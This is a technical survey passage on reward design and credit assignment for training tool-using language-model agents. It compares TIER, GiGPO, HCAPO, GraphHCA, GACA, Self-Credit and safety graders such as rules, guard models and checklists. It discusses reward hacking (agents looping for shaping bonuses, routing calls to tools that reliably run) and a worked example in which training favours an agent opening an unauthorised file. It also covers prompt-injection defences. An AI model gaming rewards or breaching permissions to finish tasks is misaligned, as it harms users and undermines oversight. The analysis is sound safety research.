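A program can check whether a tool exists and whether the arguments in a call have the right types, without judging whether the step was wise. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* prefers such checks to process reward models, which it says can be gamed like any other learned grader. The checks need no labelled steps, and for structural properties they can be exhaustive.

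Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, build a reward from four checks on the full sequence of calls:

R = (R_format + R_parse + R_exec + R_answer) / 10.

- R_format is 1 if the program can read the sequence of calls. Otherwise the whole reward is 0.
- R_parse ranges from 0 to 3, with a point each for valid tool names, parameters and data types. Each mismatch in parameters or types costs 0.25, and an invalid tool name reduces R_parse to 0.
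- R_exec is 1 if every call runs without an error.
- R_answer is 5 if the final answer is correct.

A sequence that is missing one parameter and fails to run scores (1 + 2.75) / 10 = 0.375. A sequence that runs but gives the wrong answer scores 0.5, and a fully correct one scores 1. GRPO can therefore learn from a group in which every trajectory fails, as long as they fail in different ways.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tasks that need up to six connected tool calls, such as finding a flight, reading its destination and looking up the weather there. They compared their reward with an outcome reward, given for the correct format and answer, and with ToolRL, an earlier method that rewards similarity to a reference solution. The table shows accuracy by the number of calls a task needs.

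| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| None, but three worked examples in the prompt | 85.3% | 72.1% | 59.6% | 69.6% | 57.5% | 50.3% |
| Outcome reward | 94.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ToolRL | 90.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% | 24.4% | 0% | 0% |
| TIER | 99.4% | 97.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The collapse under the outcome reward likely happened because the untrained model never completed a two-call task, so almost no group contained a success to learn from. Compounding errors cannot explain it, because if each call succeeded 94.4% of the time, two calls in a row would succeed about 89% of the time, not 1.3%. With worked examples in the prompt, the model could already chain calls. Starting the outcome-reward run from a policy trained on such examples might therefore have closed much of the gap, but this comparison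 does not test that.

ToolRL failed for another reason. Long tasks often have several valid solutions, and a reward for similarity to one of them penalises the rest.

Removing parts of the TIER reward led to reward hacking. When Kulkarni and colleagues kept the reward for calls that run but removed the check on names and parameters, the agent learned to send most queries to a few tools that reliably ran, whatever the question. Overall accuracy fell to 63.6%, below the 66.2% reached with the plain outcome reward. The researchers also had to make the correct answer worth half the total reward, because with a smaller share the agent learned to make valid calls but still gave wrong answers.

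The advantage was much smaller on an outside benchmark, BFCL v3. The untrained model scored 64.3%, compared with 66.3% after training with the outcome reward and 68.9% after training with TIER. The study used one model and simulated tools that always respond in the same way.

### Partial credit for the right calls in the right order

Cheng and colleagues also give partial credit, but they measure it against a reference sequence of calls. Half of the reward is for the individual calls and half is for their order:

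R = ½ · R_atomic + ½ · R_orch.

R_atomic averages two scores for each call, then averages the results over all the agent's calls. The first score is 1 if the call runs. The second gives a third of a point each for the right tool, the right parameter names and types, and the right values. R_orch is the share of reference calls that the agent makes after every call they depend on. If the agent pays an invoice before looking up the amount, the payment earns nothing under R_orch.

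Suppose the reference solution finds the invoice, looks up the order and pays. An agent makes all three calls in that order but enters the wrong amount, and the payment goes through. The payment call scores (⅔ + 1)/2 = 0.83, so R_atomic is 0.94, R_orch is 1 and the total is 0.97. If another trajectory in the group pays correctly, GRPO will still favour that one. If none does, the update can reinforce the wrong payment because its trajectory scored higher than the others.

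Cheng and colleagues trained two models on travel-booking tasks and measured their turn accuracy, the share of turns that the agent completes correctly before its first failure.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 queries used in training | 37.5% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 33.8% |
| 1,000 unseen queries | 34.4% | 36.4% | 13.4% | 25.8% |

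The gains of 14.6 and 17.1 points on the training queries show that models can learn these tasks from the reward. Results on unseen queries better indicate how the agent would perform in use. On those queries, Qwen3-8B improved by only 2 points in its best GRPO run and did worse than before training in the other three. Qwen2.5-7B improved in all four runs. The trained Qwen3-8B also improved on tools it had not seen, for example from 3.5% to 10.5% on web search.

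Both halves of the reward mattered. With only R_atomic, turn accuracy on the training queries was 32.2%, and the agent made valid calls without coordinating them. With only R_orch, turn accuracy was 37.5%, the same as before training, because the agent made the right calls in order but with poor arguments. These figures compare the full reward only with its parts and with no training, so they do not show how much better the full reward is than a pass/fail reward.

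TIER and this method each compute one reward for the whole sequence rather than rewarding steps as they happen. This makes the reward more detailed but gives every turn the same advantage.

### When a bonus pays for going in circles

Rewarding each step as it happens creates a different danger, because an agent can earn more by repeating a step than by finishing the task. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for fixing a bug and a bonus of 0.1 each time it opens a test file, because good programmers read the tests. An agent that opens the file twenty times and never fixes the bug earns 2, while one that fixes the bug after opening the file once earns only 1.1.

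Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 while training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle toward a goal. They gave it extra reward to help it learn, and it rode in a loop to collect that reward repeatedly. The agent steering the boat that circled a lagoon for points exploited the same kind of loophole.

The classical remedy is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives the formula. The designer chooses a function Φ that measures progress in each state and pays the agent for changes in it:

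F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount, the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Suppose Φ is 0.1 while the test file is open and 0 while it is closed, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The agent gains 0.1 when it opens the file and loses 0.1 when it closes it. However often it repeats this, its total gain never exceeds 0.1.

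The guarantee is that, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is also optimal without it. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why by adding up the payments over a trajectory of N steps. Each intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, which leaves

shaped total = original total + γ^N · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

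Unlike the starting term Φ(s_0), the final term depends on what the agent does, so it can change which policy is best. In one of Grześ's examples, an agent chooses between an ending with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000 and an ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Unless the discounting is extreme, the first ending has the higher shaped reward. The designer therefore has to set Φ to zero wherever a trajectory stops, including when the agent runs out of turns. Otherwise, an agent could get more reward by staying close to completing the task than by completing it.

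If Φ is zero at the end and rewards are not discounted, shaping changes the total reward of every trajectory in a GRPO group by the same amount, because they all start from the same state. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which cancels the change, so ordinary GRPO gains nothing from correct shaping. A method that scores each turn by the rewards from that turn onwards can benefit, because shaping subtracts Φ(s_t) from the score of turn t. For example, if Φ estimates the chance of success and is 0.75 before a turn, that turn scores +0.25 if the trajectory later succeeds and −0.75 if it fails. Subtracting Φ(s_t) can reduce noise without changing which actions the update favours on average.

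A bad measure of progress can slow training even though the guarantee ensures that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora proves that, for a family of algorithms that store an estimated value for every action in every state, shaping has the same effect as choosing different starting estimates. Good starting estimates speed up learning, but if they are too low, the agent may take exponentially long to reach the goal for the first time.

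### A step can be correct and still unsafe

Potential-based shaping also preserves any fault in the original reward. If using the unauthorised file earns the agent the most reward under the payment test, it will still be the best strategy after shaping.

The other step scores have the same gap. Suppose the invoice agent has five steps left after taking the bank details from the unauthorised file, or eight if it asks a colleague instead. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, continuations succeed 77% of the time after the breach and 66% of the time after asking a colleague. The score of 0.75, from six successes in eight continuations, would be about right for the breach, and asking a colleague would score lower on average.

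Human labels may not help. Uesato and colleagues told labellers to mark a step as a major mistake if it stated something false, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. Opening the file meets neither condition. It would also pass every check in TIER, because the tool exists, the arguments are valid and the call runs. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an agent can explore safely and with few resources during training.

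Lightman and colleagues call process supervision inherently safer than outcome supervision because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. That advantage covers only the qualities people consider when they endorse a step. A labeller who judges only whether each turn helps to pay the invoice supplies a dense reward with a single objective. Asking labellers whether they approve of each action, not just whether it is useful, would make the reward reflect more of what they care about.

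If the reward doesn't cover conduct, better step scores could make the agent unsafe sooner. When the reward comes only at the end of the task, the advantage of opening the file is hard to detect among dozens of other turns. An accurate score for each turn credits that advantage to the call that opened the file, so the agent can learn the breach from fewer trajectories.

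## Estimating each turn's credit from the final result

Even without step labels or a program to check the steps, a designer can use the final result to estimate each turn's credit separately instead of giving every turn the same credit. Trajectories for the same task often pass through the same situation and then diverge, and comparing their outcomes can show which choice worked better. Several recent methods keep the outcome reward and change only how the update divides it among the turns.

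### The learned value function

PPO already divides the result this way, using its second network, called the value function or critic. In the simplest version, a turn's credit is the change in the critic's predicted reward. If the critic estimates a 50% chance of success before the invoice agent finds the purchase order and 75% afterwards, the turn that finds it gets +0.25. That turn keeps its credit even if the agent later pays the wrong amount.

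GRPO dropped the critic because it is large and, when rewards are sparse, inaccurate. A policy that seldom succeeds gives the critic few successes to learn from. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also cites the memory the critic needs and the instability it causes in training.

The test results are less one-sided. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with GRPO on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks and WebShop's shopping tasks. With a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters, PPO succeeded on 54.4% of the household tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. With 7 billion parameters, PPO was slightly ahead on both benchmarks, but the differences were within the spread between training runs. For the larger model, memory use is therefore a better-supported objection to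 PPO than unreliability.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, needs no critic. Two long transcripts are rarely identical, but the environment often returns to the same state, such as a particular page of search results. GiGPO finds the states that recur within a group of trajectories, collects the actions taken from each state and compares the rewards that followed.

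Suppose three trajectories reach the same web page. Two click link X and succeed, and one clicks link Y and fails. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.58. Each click on X therefore gets a step-level advantage of +0.58, and the click on Y gets −1.15. GiGPO adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole trajectory:

A = A_trajectory + ω · A_step.

If these three trajectories make up the whole group, their GRPO advantages are also +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15. With the weight ω set to 1, as in the experiments, each click on X gets a total advantage of +1.15 and the click on Y gets −2.31. A turn at a state that occurs only once keeps its GRPO advantage. At an earlier page where all three trajectories took the same action, the step-level advantages all apply to that action and cancel out.

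GiGPO also discounts the reward for each step of delay. In a WebShop example, an agent opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. Both clicks belong to a successful trajectory, but the wrong one came earlier, so its reward is discounted more. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a click two steps before the purchase is worth 0.90 and one four steps before it is worth 0.81. Clicking through to the next page in a failed trajectory is worth 0.

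The method works only if states recur. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred throughout training, partly because an untrained agent wanders in loops. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that in more complex environments, small differences can keep equivalent states from being matched. The method could also produce false matches. For example, if two trajectories show the same payment form but only one has obtained approval, a comparison based on the visible form would treat them as equivalent.

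### Estimating how far an action explains the result

Hindsight methods start from a trajectory that succeeded and estimate how much more likely the success makes each action. They use the ratio

ρ = P(action | state, success) / P(action | state).

Suppose the invoice agent opens the unauthorised file in half its attempts and asks a colleague in the other half. At the success rates calculated earlier, 60% for opening the file and 51% for asking, about 54% of its successes involve the file, so the ratio is 0.54/0.50 = 1.08 for opening it and 0.92 for asking. A ratio above 1 means the action is more common among successes than among all attempts.

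The difficulty is estimating the numerator. Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. HCAPO replaces the original probability in the denominator with the average of these new probabilities over the trajectory. It then limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, multiplies it by the discounted final reward, standardises the result and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

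This is a rough substitute for the ratio in the theory. A turn with predictable wording can score above the trajectory's average even if it made no difference to the result. The ratio also has no effect in a failed trajectory, where the final reward is 0. Zhang's warning about unchecked proxies applies to such ratios too.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid the extra pass through the model. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it, which for opening the file is 0.60/0.555 = 1.08 again. GraphHCA therefore needs only one number per state, its chance of success Φ. It merges a group's trajectories into a graph in which identical states share a node, sets Φ to 1 at success and 0 at failure, and works backwards:

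Φ(s) = 0.95 × the average of Φ over the states that followed s.

An action's credit is log Φ(next state) − log Φ(current state), where Φ is floored at 0.01 to keep the logarithm finite. GraphHCA standardises this credit across the actions taken from the same state and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

GraphHCA and GiGPO give different credit if a fourth trajectory also clicks X on the web page, reaches the same next page as the other two clicks on X, and then fails because of a later mistake. GiGPO compares rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so this click on X gets −0.87, the same as the click on Y. GraphHCA gives all three clicks on X the same credit because they lead to the same page, from which two of the three trajectories succeed. After standardising, each click on X gets +0.5 and the click on Y gets −1.5.

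The exact result assumes that an action always leads to the same next state and that the chance of success depends only on that state. A colleague who sometimes doesn't reply breaks the first assumption. Asking that colleague would then get good or bad credit depending on whether they replied, although the agent did the same thing each time.

### Mixing trajectory-level and step-level credit

Both kinds of credit have errors. Trajectory-level credit uses the whole result but spreads it over every turn. Step-level credit separates the turns, but it may rest on only two or three comparisons. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which adjusts the mixture at each turn:

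A = (1 − λ) · A_trajectory + λ · A_step, where λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1).

Here c is the improbability of the model's response at that turn, divided by the average for the trajectory. An average turn has c = 1 and takes 75% of its credit from the step-level comparison, while a turn with c = 2 takes all of its credit from that comparison. The reasoning is that a model tends to assign lower probability to its wording where it could have acted differently, and comparing actions is most useful where different actions lead to different results.

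On ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, trajectory-level credit alone gave 85.9% success and step-level credit alone gave 84.6%. An equal mixture gave 93.1%, and the adaptive mixture gave 96.9%. Shuffling the scores among the turns of each trajectory lowered success to 88.5%, so it mattered which turns got which weights.

It is less clear why it mattered. In a separate check on 64 states, the model varied its actions more at high-scoring turns, but there was no clear evidence that the choice of action affected the result more there. The main figure also comes from the best of many checkpoints in a single training run of 300 updates, and that checkpoint was chosen using the same evaluation tasks. After 150 updates, the length of the GiGPO runs, success was 92.2%.

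### What the gains amount to

The four methods were tested on the same two benchmarks with the same two sizes of Qwen2.5, but their results are less comparable than this suggests. The table gives success rates and the time each method adds to training. The GiGPO figures from Feng and colleagues are for the version that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Method | Household, 1.5B | Household, 7B | Shopping, 1.5B | Shopping, 7B | Added time |
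|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, in Feng and colleagues | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% | none |
| GiGPO, in Feng and colleagues | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% | 0.15% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% | 8.3% of the total |
| GRPO, in Zhu and colleagues | 71.1% | 73.4% | 64.1% | 75.4% | none |
| GiGPO, in Zhu and colleagues | 89.5% | 93.8% | 74.2% | 82.0% | about the same as above |
| GraphHCA | 95.7% | 96.9% | 81.3% | 82.4% | 0.06% |
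| GACA | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% | 0.17% |

Every method beats GRPO in its own comparison, usually by 10 points or more, so dividing the credit among turns clearly helps on these tasks. The ranking of the methods is much less certain. On shopping with the larger model, plain GRPO scores 66.1% in one paper and 75.4% in another. That 9.3-point gap is bigger than most of the differences between the newer methods, and GraphHCA leads GiGPO by only 0.4 points in that setting.

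HCAPO's advantage over GiGPO is even smaller. Tan and colleagues took GiGPO's results from the original GiGPO paper and compared HCAPO with the version that divides by the standard deviation, which scored 72.8% on shopping with the larger model. The version without that division scored 75.2%, higher than HCAPO. On question answering with a search tool, they report an average accuracy of 48.3% for HCAPO with the 7-billion-parameter model, but the seven individual scores average 47.3%, compared with 47.2% for GiGPO. HCAPO does better on the household tasks when it also spreads credit between neighbouring turns, reaching 96.9% with the larger model, the same as GraphHCA.

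Zhu and colleagues also tested a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The model solved 84.0% of levels when trained with GraphHCA, 79.0% with GiGPO and 71.1% with GRPO.

### Having the model cite the turns that mattered

Open-ended web research has fewer repeated states than a household simulator. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gets step-level credit from the summaries the agent already has to write when its transcript grows too long. Each summary replaces the transcript and must cite the turns whose findings were decisive, usually two to five.

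An agent could exploit citations alone by citing every turn, so Self-Credit checks them against the other trajectories for the same question. Two searches match if the documents they return overlap by at least 60%, and two page visits match if they open the same document. The method then multiplies the trajectory's GRPO advantage at each cited turn by a weight.

In a successful trajectory, the weight on a cited turn's advantage is usually 1.5. It rises to 2.5 if at least two successful trajectories and no failed ones cite a matching turn, and falls to 1 if a failed trajectory also cites a matching turn. In a failed trajectory, the weight is 1 unless at least two failed trajectories and no successful ones cite a matching turn. In that case, it starts at 1.5 and falls gradually to 1 during training, to allow more exploration later. Turns that the agent does not cite keep their ordinary advantage.

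Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches in a fixed collection of documents.

| Training | Accuracy, 32B | Accuracy, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3% | 27.7% |
| GiGPO | 38.2% | 26.1% |
| Summaries, with the same credit for every turn | 36.9% | 32.1% |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% | 40.6% |
| Self-Credit without the comparison between trajectories | 41.0% | 28.9% |
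| Self-Credit with random citations | 38.6% | 32.5% |

The third row separates the benefit of summaries from that of better credit. Better credit added about 10 points for the larger model and 8.5 for the smaller. When credit relied on the citations without comparing trajectories, the smaller model scored lower than it did with plain summaries, so the comparison accounts for much of the gain. The test had only 83 questions, so each is worth 1.2 points.

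On GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, a small Gemma 4 model scored 23.4% before training, 39.2% after training with Self-Credit and 34.3% after training with GRPO. Training with GiGPO lowered its score to 13.3%. On a second research benchmark, xBench-DeepSearch, the scores were 16.7% with Self-Credit, 11.3% with GRPO and 12.0% with GiGPO. GiGPO's large gains in simulators therefore do not carry over reliably to the open web.

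Comparing the citations needs no extra model calls, but writing the summaries does. The resulting agents also take more turns. The 32-billion-parameter agent took about 39 per question, compared with 13 after training with GRPO. Yin and colleagues used 64 Nvidia B200 processors. They acknowledge that Self-Credit treats turns as independent contributions, although an agent can open a document only after a search has found it.

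### Precise credit for the wrong objective

None of these papers measured harmful actions. GiGPO, HCAPO, GraphHCA and GACA measured task completion, and Self-Credit measured correct answers. HCAPO and GACA subtract a small penalty for invalid actions, but it applies only to commands the environment cannot carry out.

These methods can detect a wrong push in Sokoban because it lowers the chance of solving the level. But if a breach of privacy helps the agent finish its task, the final result counts as evidence in favour of the breach.

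Suppose eight trajectories of the invoice task reach the point where the agent needs the supplier's bank details. In four, the agent opens the unauthorised file, and three of those succeed. In the other four, it asks a colleague, who always replies, and two of those succeed. The table gives each action's average advantage, calculated without GiGPO's discount.

| Method | Opening the file | Asking a colleague |
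|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| GiGPO | +0.48 | −0.48 |
| GraphHCA | +1.18 | −1.18 |

All three methods favour the breach, but GraphHCA does so about five times as strongly as GRPO, partly because it standardises credit among the actions taken from the same state. With four trajectories on each side, the step-level advantages are about ±0.94 however small the difference in success, so a slight benefit from the breach counts as much as a decisive one.

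Self-Credit could have a similar effect. The file supplied the bank details, so the agent would have good reason to cite the turn in which it opened the file. If the agent cites that turn in the three successes but not in the failure, the turn's advantage in each success rises from 0.72 to 1.81.

Because GiGPO compares discounted rewards, it still favours the breach once both routes always succeed, whereas GRPO does not. The discounted reward is 0.77 for opening the file, which leaves five steps, and 0.66 for asking, which leaves eight. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that gap into advantages of +0.94 for the breach and −0.94 for asking, even though all eight payments were correct. Without the division, the advantages are only about ±0.06, but they still favour the breach. Only a filter that discards groups whose final results are all the same would remove this pressure.

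HCAPO also favours shorter trajectories. On the shopping tasks, it cut the average from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. Tan and colleagues count this as a benefit because the agent dropped redundant actions, but in an office, rechecking the amount or asking a colleague a question might look just as redundant. HCAPO has a "do-no-harm" rule that removes negative step-level credit from successful trajectories. This would protect the question to a colleague from a penalty, but also the call that opened the file.

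The same precision helps if the final reward penalizes the breach. If the designer subtracts 1 from the reward of every trajectory that opens the file, GiGPO's average advantage for opening it in the group of eight falls from +0.48 to −1.17, compared with −0.59 under GRPO. GraphHCA works only with success or failure, so the designer would have to count a breach as a failure. In both cases the grader still scores each trajectory once, but it has to be able to detect a breach.

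## Writing safety rewards for tool-using agents

The designer needs a grader that can detect a breach in order to penalise it in the final reward. For the invoice agent, a log of file permissions is enough. But developers also want agents to refuse criminal requests, ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, and ask before deleting someone's files, and no single log covers all of these behaviours.

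Four kinds of grader can turn such wishes into a reward. Fixed rules assign a required behaviour to each type of request. A *guard model* is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. A checklist splits safe behaviour into separate criteria for each task. A judge compares two trajectories and picks the safer one. The hidden-state penalty that repaired the search agents is another option, but it requires access to the model's internals.

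| Grader | What the designer supplies | Cost of scoring | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A class for every request and a required behaviour for each class | Almost nothing | Limits on what is allowed that come to light only during the task |
| Guard model | A trained classifier | One model call per trajectory | Harmful tool calls, if it reads only the final message |
| Checklist | Criteria for every task | Little, if programs can check the criteria | Harms that nobody listed |
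| Pairwise judge | A short instruction and a capable judge | 6 model calls for a group of 4, 28 for a group of 8, 120 for a group of 16 | A fault that every trajectory in the group shares |

### Rules for three kinds of request

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into benign, sensitive and malicious. For a benign request, the agent must make a well-formed tool call without asking for confirmation. For a malicious one, it must refuse and call no tools. For a sensitive one, such as deleting a directory, it must ask the user to confirm and then follow the answer. A simulated user answers yes or no at random, so the agent has to respond to the answer instead of always going ahead. The reward is 1 if the agent follows the rule for the class and formats its output correctly, and 0 otherwise.

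Tool outputs get the same three labels, because an attacker can plant instructions in them, an attack called *prompt injection*. If a tool returns such instructions, the agent must warn the user and wait for confirmation.

The rule for malicious requests originally banned only tool calls. The model could still attempt a call without the marker used to detect it, so the researchers trained a classifier to check that the reply was a refusal.

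Sha and colleagues had a DeepSeek model write 20,000 requests and 5,000 tool outputs, then trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The table shows the results of training against both kinds of threat. BFCL is a benchmark of ordinary tool calling, and BFCL-Live is part of it.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own malicious requests (higher is safer) | 0.9 | 99.9 | 5.6 | 99.2 |
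| Their own sensitive requests (higher is safer) | 0 | 97.3 | 0 | 86.2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench (higher is safer) | 15.3 | 50.1 | 31.9 | 43.5 |
| InjecAgent, a prompt injection test (lower is safer) | 36.8 | 28.3 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| BFCL accuracy | 95.3 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 67.3 |
| BFCL-Live accuracy | 75.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 42.2 |

The models nearly mastered the researchers' own tests, which follow the same three classes as the training data, but improved much less on Agent-SafetyBench. Sha and colleagues conclude that the training preserves usefulness. Their own utility test supports this, with the larger model's score rising from 75.0 to 94.6, but the BFCL-Live results do not. One possible cause is that the rule for benign requests gives full reward for any well-formed call, even if the agent picked the wrong tool or entered the wrong values.

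Protection against one threat did not reliably carry over to the other. When the researchers trained the models only against malicious users, the smaller model also became safer on InjecAgent, where its score fell from 36.8 to 26.7. The larger model reached 88.8 on Agent-SafetyBench but became much easier to attack on InjecAgent, where its score rose from 12.4 to 51.4.

The rules have a more basic limitation for the invoice agent. The designer classes paying a supplier as a benign request, so a trajectory that opens the unauthorised file and pays the right amount earns the full reward. The agent finds out which files it may open only while doing the task, after the designer has classed the request.

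Models already struggle when how risky a task looks doesn't match whether it is allowed. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) contains four versions of each of 1,000 office-style and technical workflows, varying separately whether the task looks risky and whether the agent is allowed to do it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed safe on 99.5% of the tasks that looked routine but were forbidden, and completed only 28.7% of those that looked risky but were authorised. By contrast, a version of Qwen3.8-27B with its refusals removed completed 90.2% of the authorised tasks and stayed safe on 66.4% of the forbidden ones. A reward based on the wording of the request could make models rely even more on how risky a task looks.

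Rules can instead refer to what the agent does. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) divides tools into standard and risky ones and ranks trajectories by how the agent used them. Success with standard tools scores highest. Using a risky tool is acceptable after a serious attempt with the standard ones, but using one straight away gets the largest penalty. A failed trajectory can still earn partial credit if the agent explored standard tools and did not escalate needlessly. Under this rule, an invoice agent that asks a colleague and gets no reply would score higher than one that immediately opens the restricted file. The designer has to define what counts as a serious attempt, or the agent could learn to make a token one.

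### When every attempt gets the same verdict

With a guard model, the designer doesn't have to write rules, but a yes-or-no verdict gives GRPO little to compare. If the policy seldom handles a harmful request safely, many groups will contain only unsafe trajectories, which all get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) analyses what happens when the safety reward provides no signal. Only the terms that regulate training remain. One discourages drift from the original model, and the other, an entropy bonus, encourages varied output. If nearly all the responses the model is likely to produce are unsafe, the bonus spreads probability among them, and the model becomes unsafe in more ways without becoming any safer. Fixed rules that give a reward of 0 or 1 have the same weakness. A checklist and a pairwise judge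 are both meant to fix it by separating trajectories that a single verdict would score alike.

### A checklist for each task

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, give every training task its own rubric, with yes-or-no criteria in four dimensions:

- Tool-use safety covers which tools the agent calls and in what order.
- Argument safety covers what the agent enters into them, such as passwords or amounts above a limit.
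- Response safety covers the final message, including whether the agent refuses when it should.
- Helpfulness covers whether the agent completes a legitimate task.

The reward for a completed trajectory is a weighted average of the four scores:

R = Σ wᵢ · rᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where rᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1.

Here pᵢ is the weighted share of the criteria in dimension i that the trajectory meets, so each rᵢ runs from −1 to 1. The weights wᵢ depend on the type of task.

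| Dimension | Weight in harmful tasks | Weight in sensitive tasks | Weight in benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use safety | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Argument safety | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Response safety | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |

A trajectory that runs out of tokens gets a reward of −0.5 instead. A trajectory loses 0.6 if its final message contains no reasoning, because the policy might otherwise stop reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria.

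Suppose a designer treats the invoice as a sensitive task and writes two equally weighted tool-use criteria: look up the order before paying, and leave the unauthorised file alone. The four trajectories from the first invoice example all look up the order and meet every argument and response criterion. The designer can also make the file criterion strict, so that violating it gives the whole tool-use dimension a penalty score. The last two columns assume a penalty of −1.

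| Trajectory | Reward | Advantage | Reward, strict | Advantage, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: succeeds, safe | 1.00 | +1.16 | 1.00 | +1.22 |
| B: succeeds, unsafe | 0.71 | +0.39 | 0.41 | 0 |
| C: fails, safe | 0.41 | −0.39 | 0.41 | 0 |
| D: fails, unsafe | 0.12 | −1.16 | −0.18 | −1.22 |

The checklist separates A from B, which the payment test could not do. But with an ordinary criterion, the update still reinforces B and discourages C. Even the strict criterion only makes B and C equal, because tool use and helpfulness have the same weight. Listing a harm therefore does not ensure that the agent will avoid it when that means failing the task.

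OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generated the training tasks, their simulated environments and the checklists. A guard model classifies whether the final message is a refusal, and ordinary programs check every other criterion. Scoring therefore takes little compute, and a full training run of Qwen3-8B took about three and a half hours on eight processors. The 2,353 training cases consisted of 2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign tasks.

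### How the checklist compared with rules and a guard model

Loye and colleagues trained three models and compared their checklist with four alternatives. The first uses rules that follow those of Sha and colleagues but drop the request for confirmation. The second uses a guard model that reads the user's request and the agent's final message, then awards 1 or −1. The other two do not collect new trajectories as the policy changes. One imitates safe examples, and the other uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the better of two stored responses.

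Average risk combines four benchmarks that cover unsafe tool use, harmful requests, and prompt injection through the user's message or a tool. Accuracy is measured on ordinary tool calls in BFCL.

| Training | Qwen3-8B risk | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-14B risk | Qwen3-14B accuracy | GLM-4.7-Flash risk | GLM-4.7-Flash accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 83.7% | 54.8% | 85.3% | 37.1% | 68.4% |
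| Rules | 24.2% | 80.8% | 26.4% | 81.2% | 24.6% | 0% |
| Guard model | 26.0% | 79.2% | 27.7% | 82.3% | 20.7% | 0% |
| DPO | 37.6% | 60.7% | 11.8% | 0.2% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Imitation | 39.1% | 57.6% | 38.1% | 57.0% | 36.8% | 65.0% |
| Checklist | 15.9% | 79.5% | 24.8% | 82.5% | 28.2% | 71.0% |

On Qwen3-8B, the checklist cut average risk by more than two thirds and lowered tool-use accuracy by about four points, roughly the same drop as with the rules and the guard model. It also scored highest on a test of tool-related hallucination, with 61.6, compared with 53.5 for the rules and 33.6 before training.

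The advantage nearly disappeared on Qwen3-14B, where the checklist beat the rules by only 1.6 points. Attacks in the user's message still succeeded 78.0% of the time after training with the checklist and 77.8% after training with the rules. The researchers repeated only the runs that had collapsed, so a gap this small could be due to chance.

Four runs collapsed: DPO on Qwen3-14B, and every method except imitation and the checklist on GLM-4.7-Flash. These models repeated text or stopped calling tools, and two further attempts with different random seeds also collapsed. The collapsed models' low risk scores are misleading, since a model that cannot use tools can do little harm with them. The checklist kept GLM-4.7-Flash working and improved its accuracy, but the safety gain was modest. Loye and colleagues suggest that this model may have less capacity to learn from such a reward because it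 uses only a small part of its network for each token.

These comparisons do not show that a checklist is better than a single verdict given the same information, because the guard model never received the tool calls. Unlike the checklist programs, it could not penalise an agent that opened a private file and then wrote a polite summary. A fairer comparison would have given the guard model the whole trajectory.

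Removing one dimension at a time from the Qwen3-8B reward gave mixed results. The safety score here is 100% minus average risk.

| Dimensions in the reward | Safety score | Tool-use accuracy |
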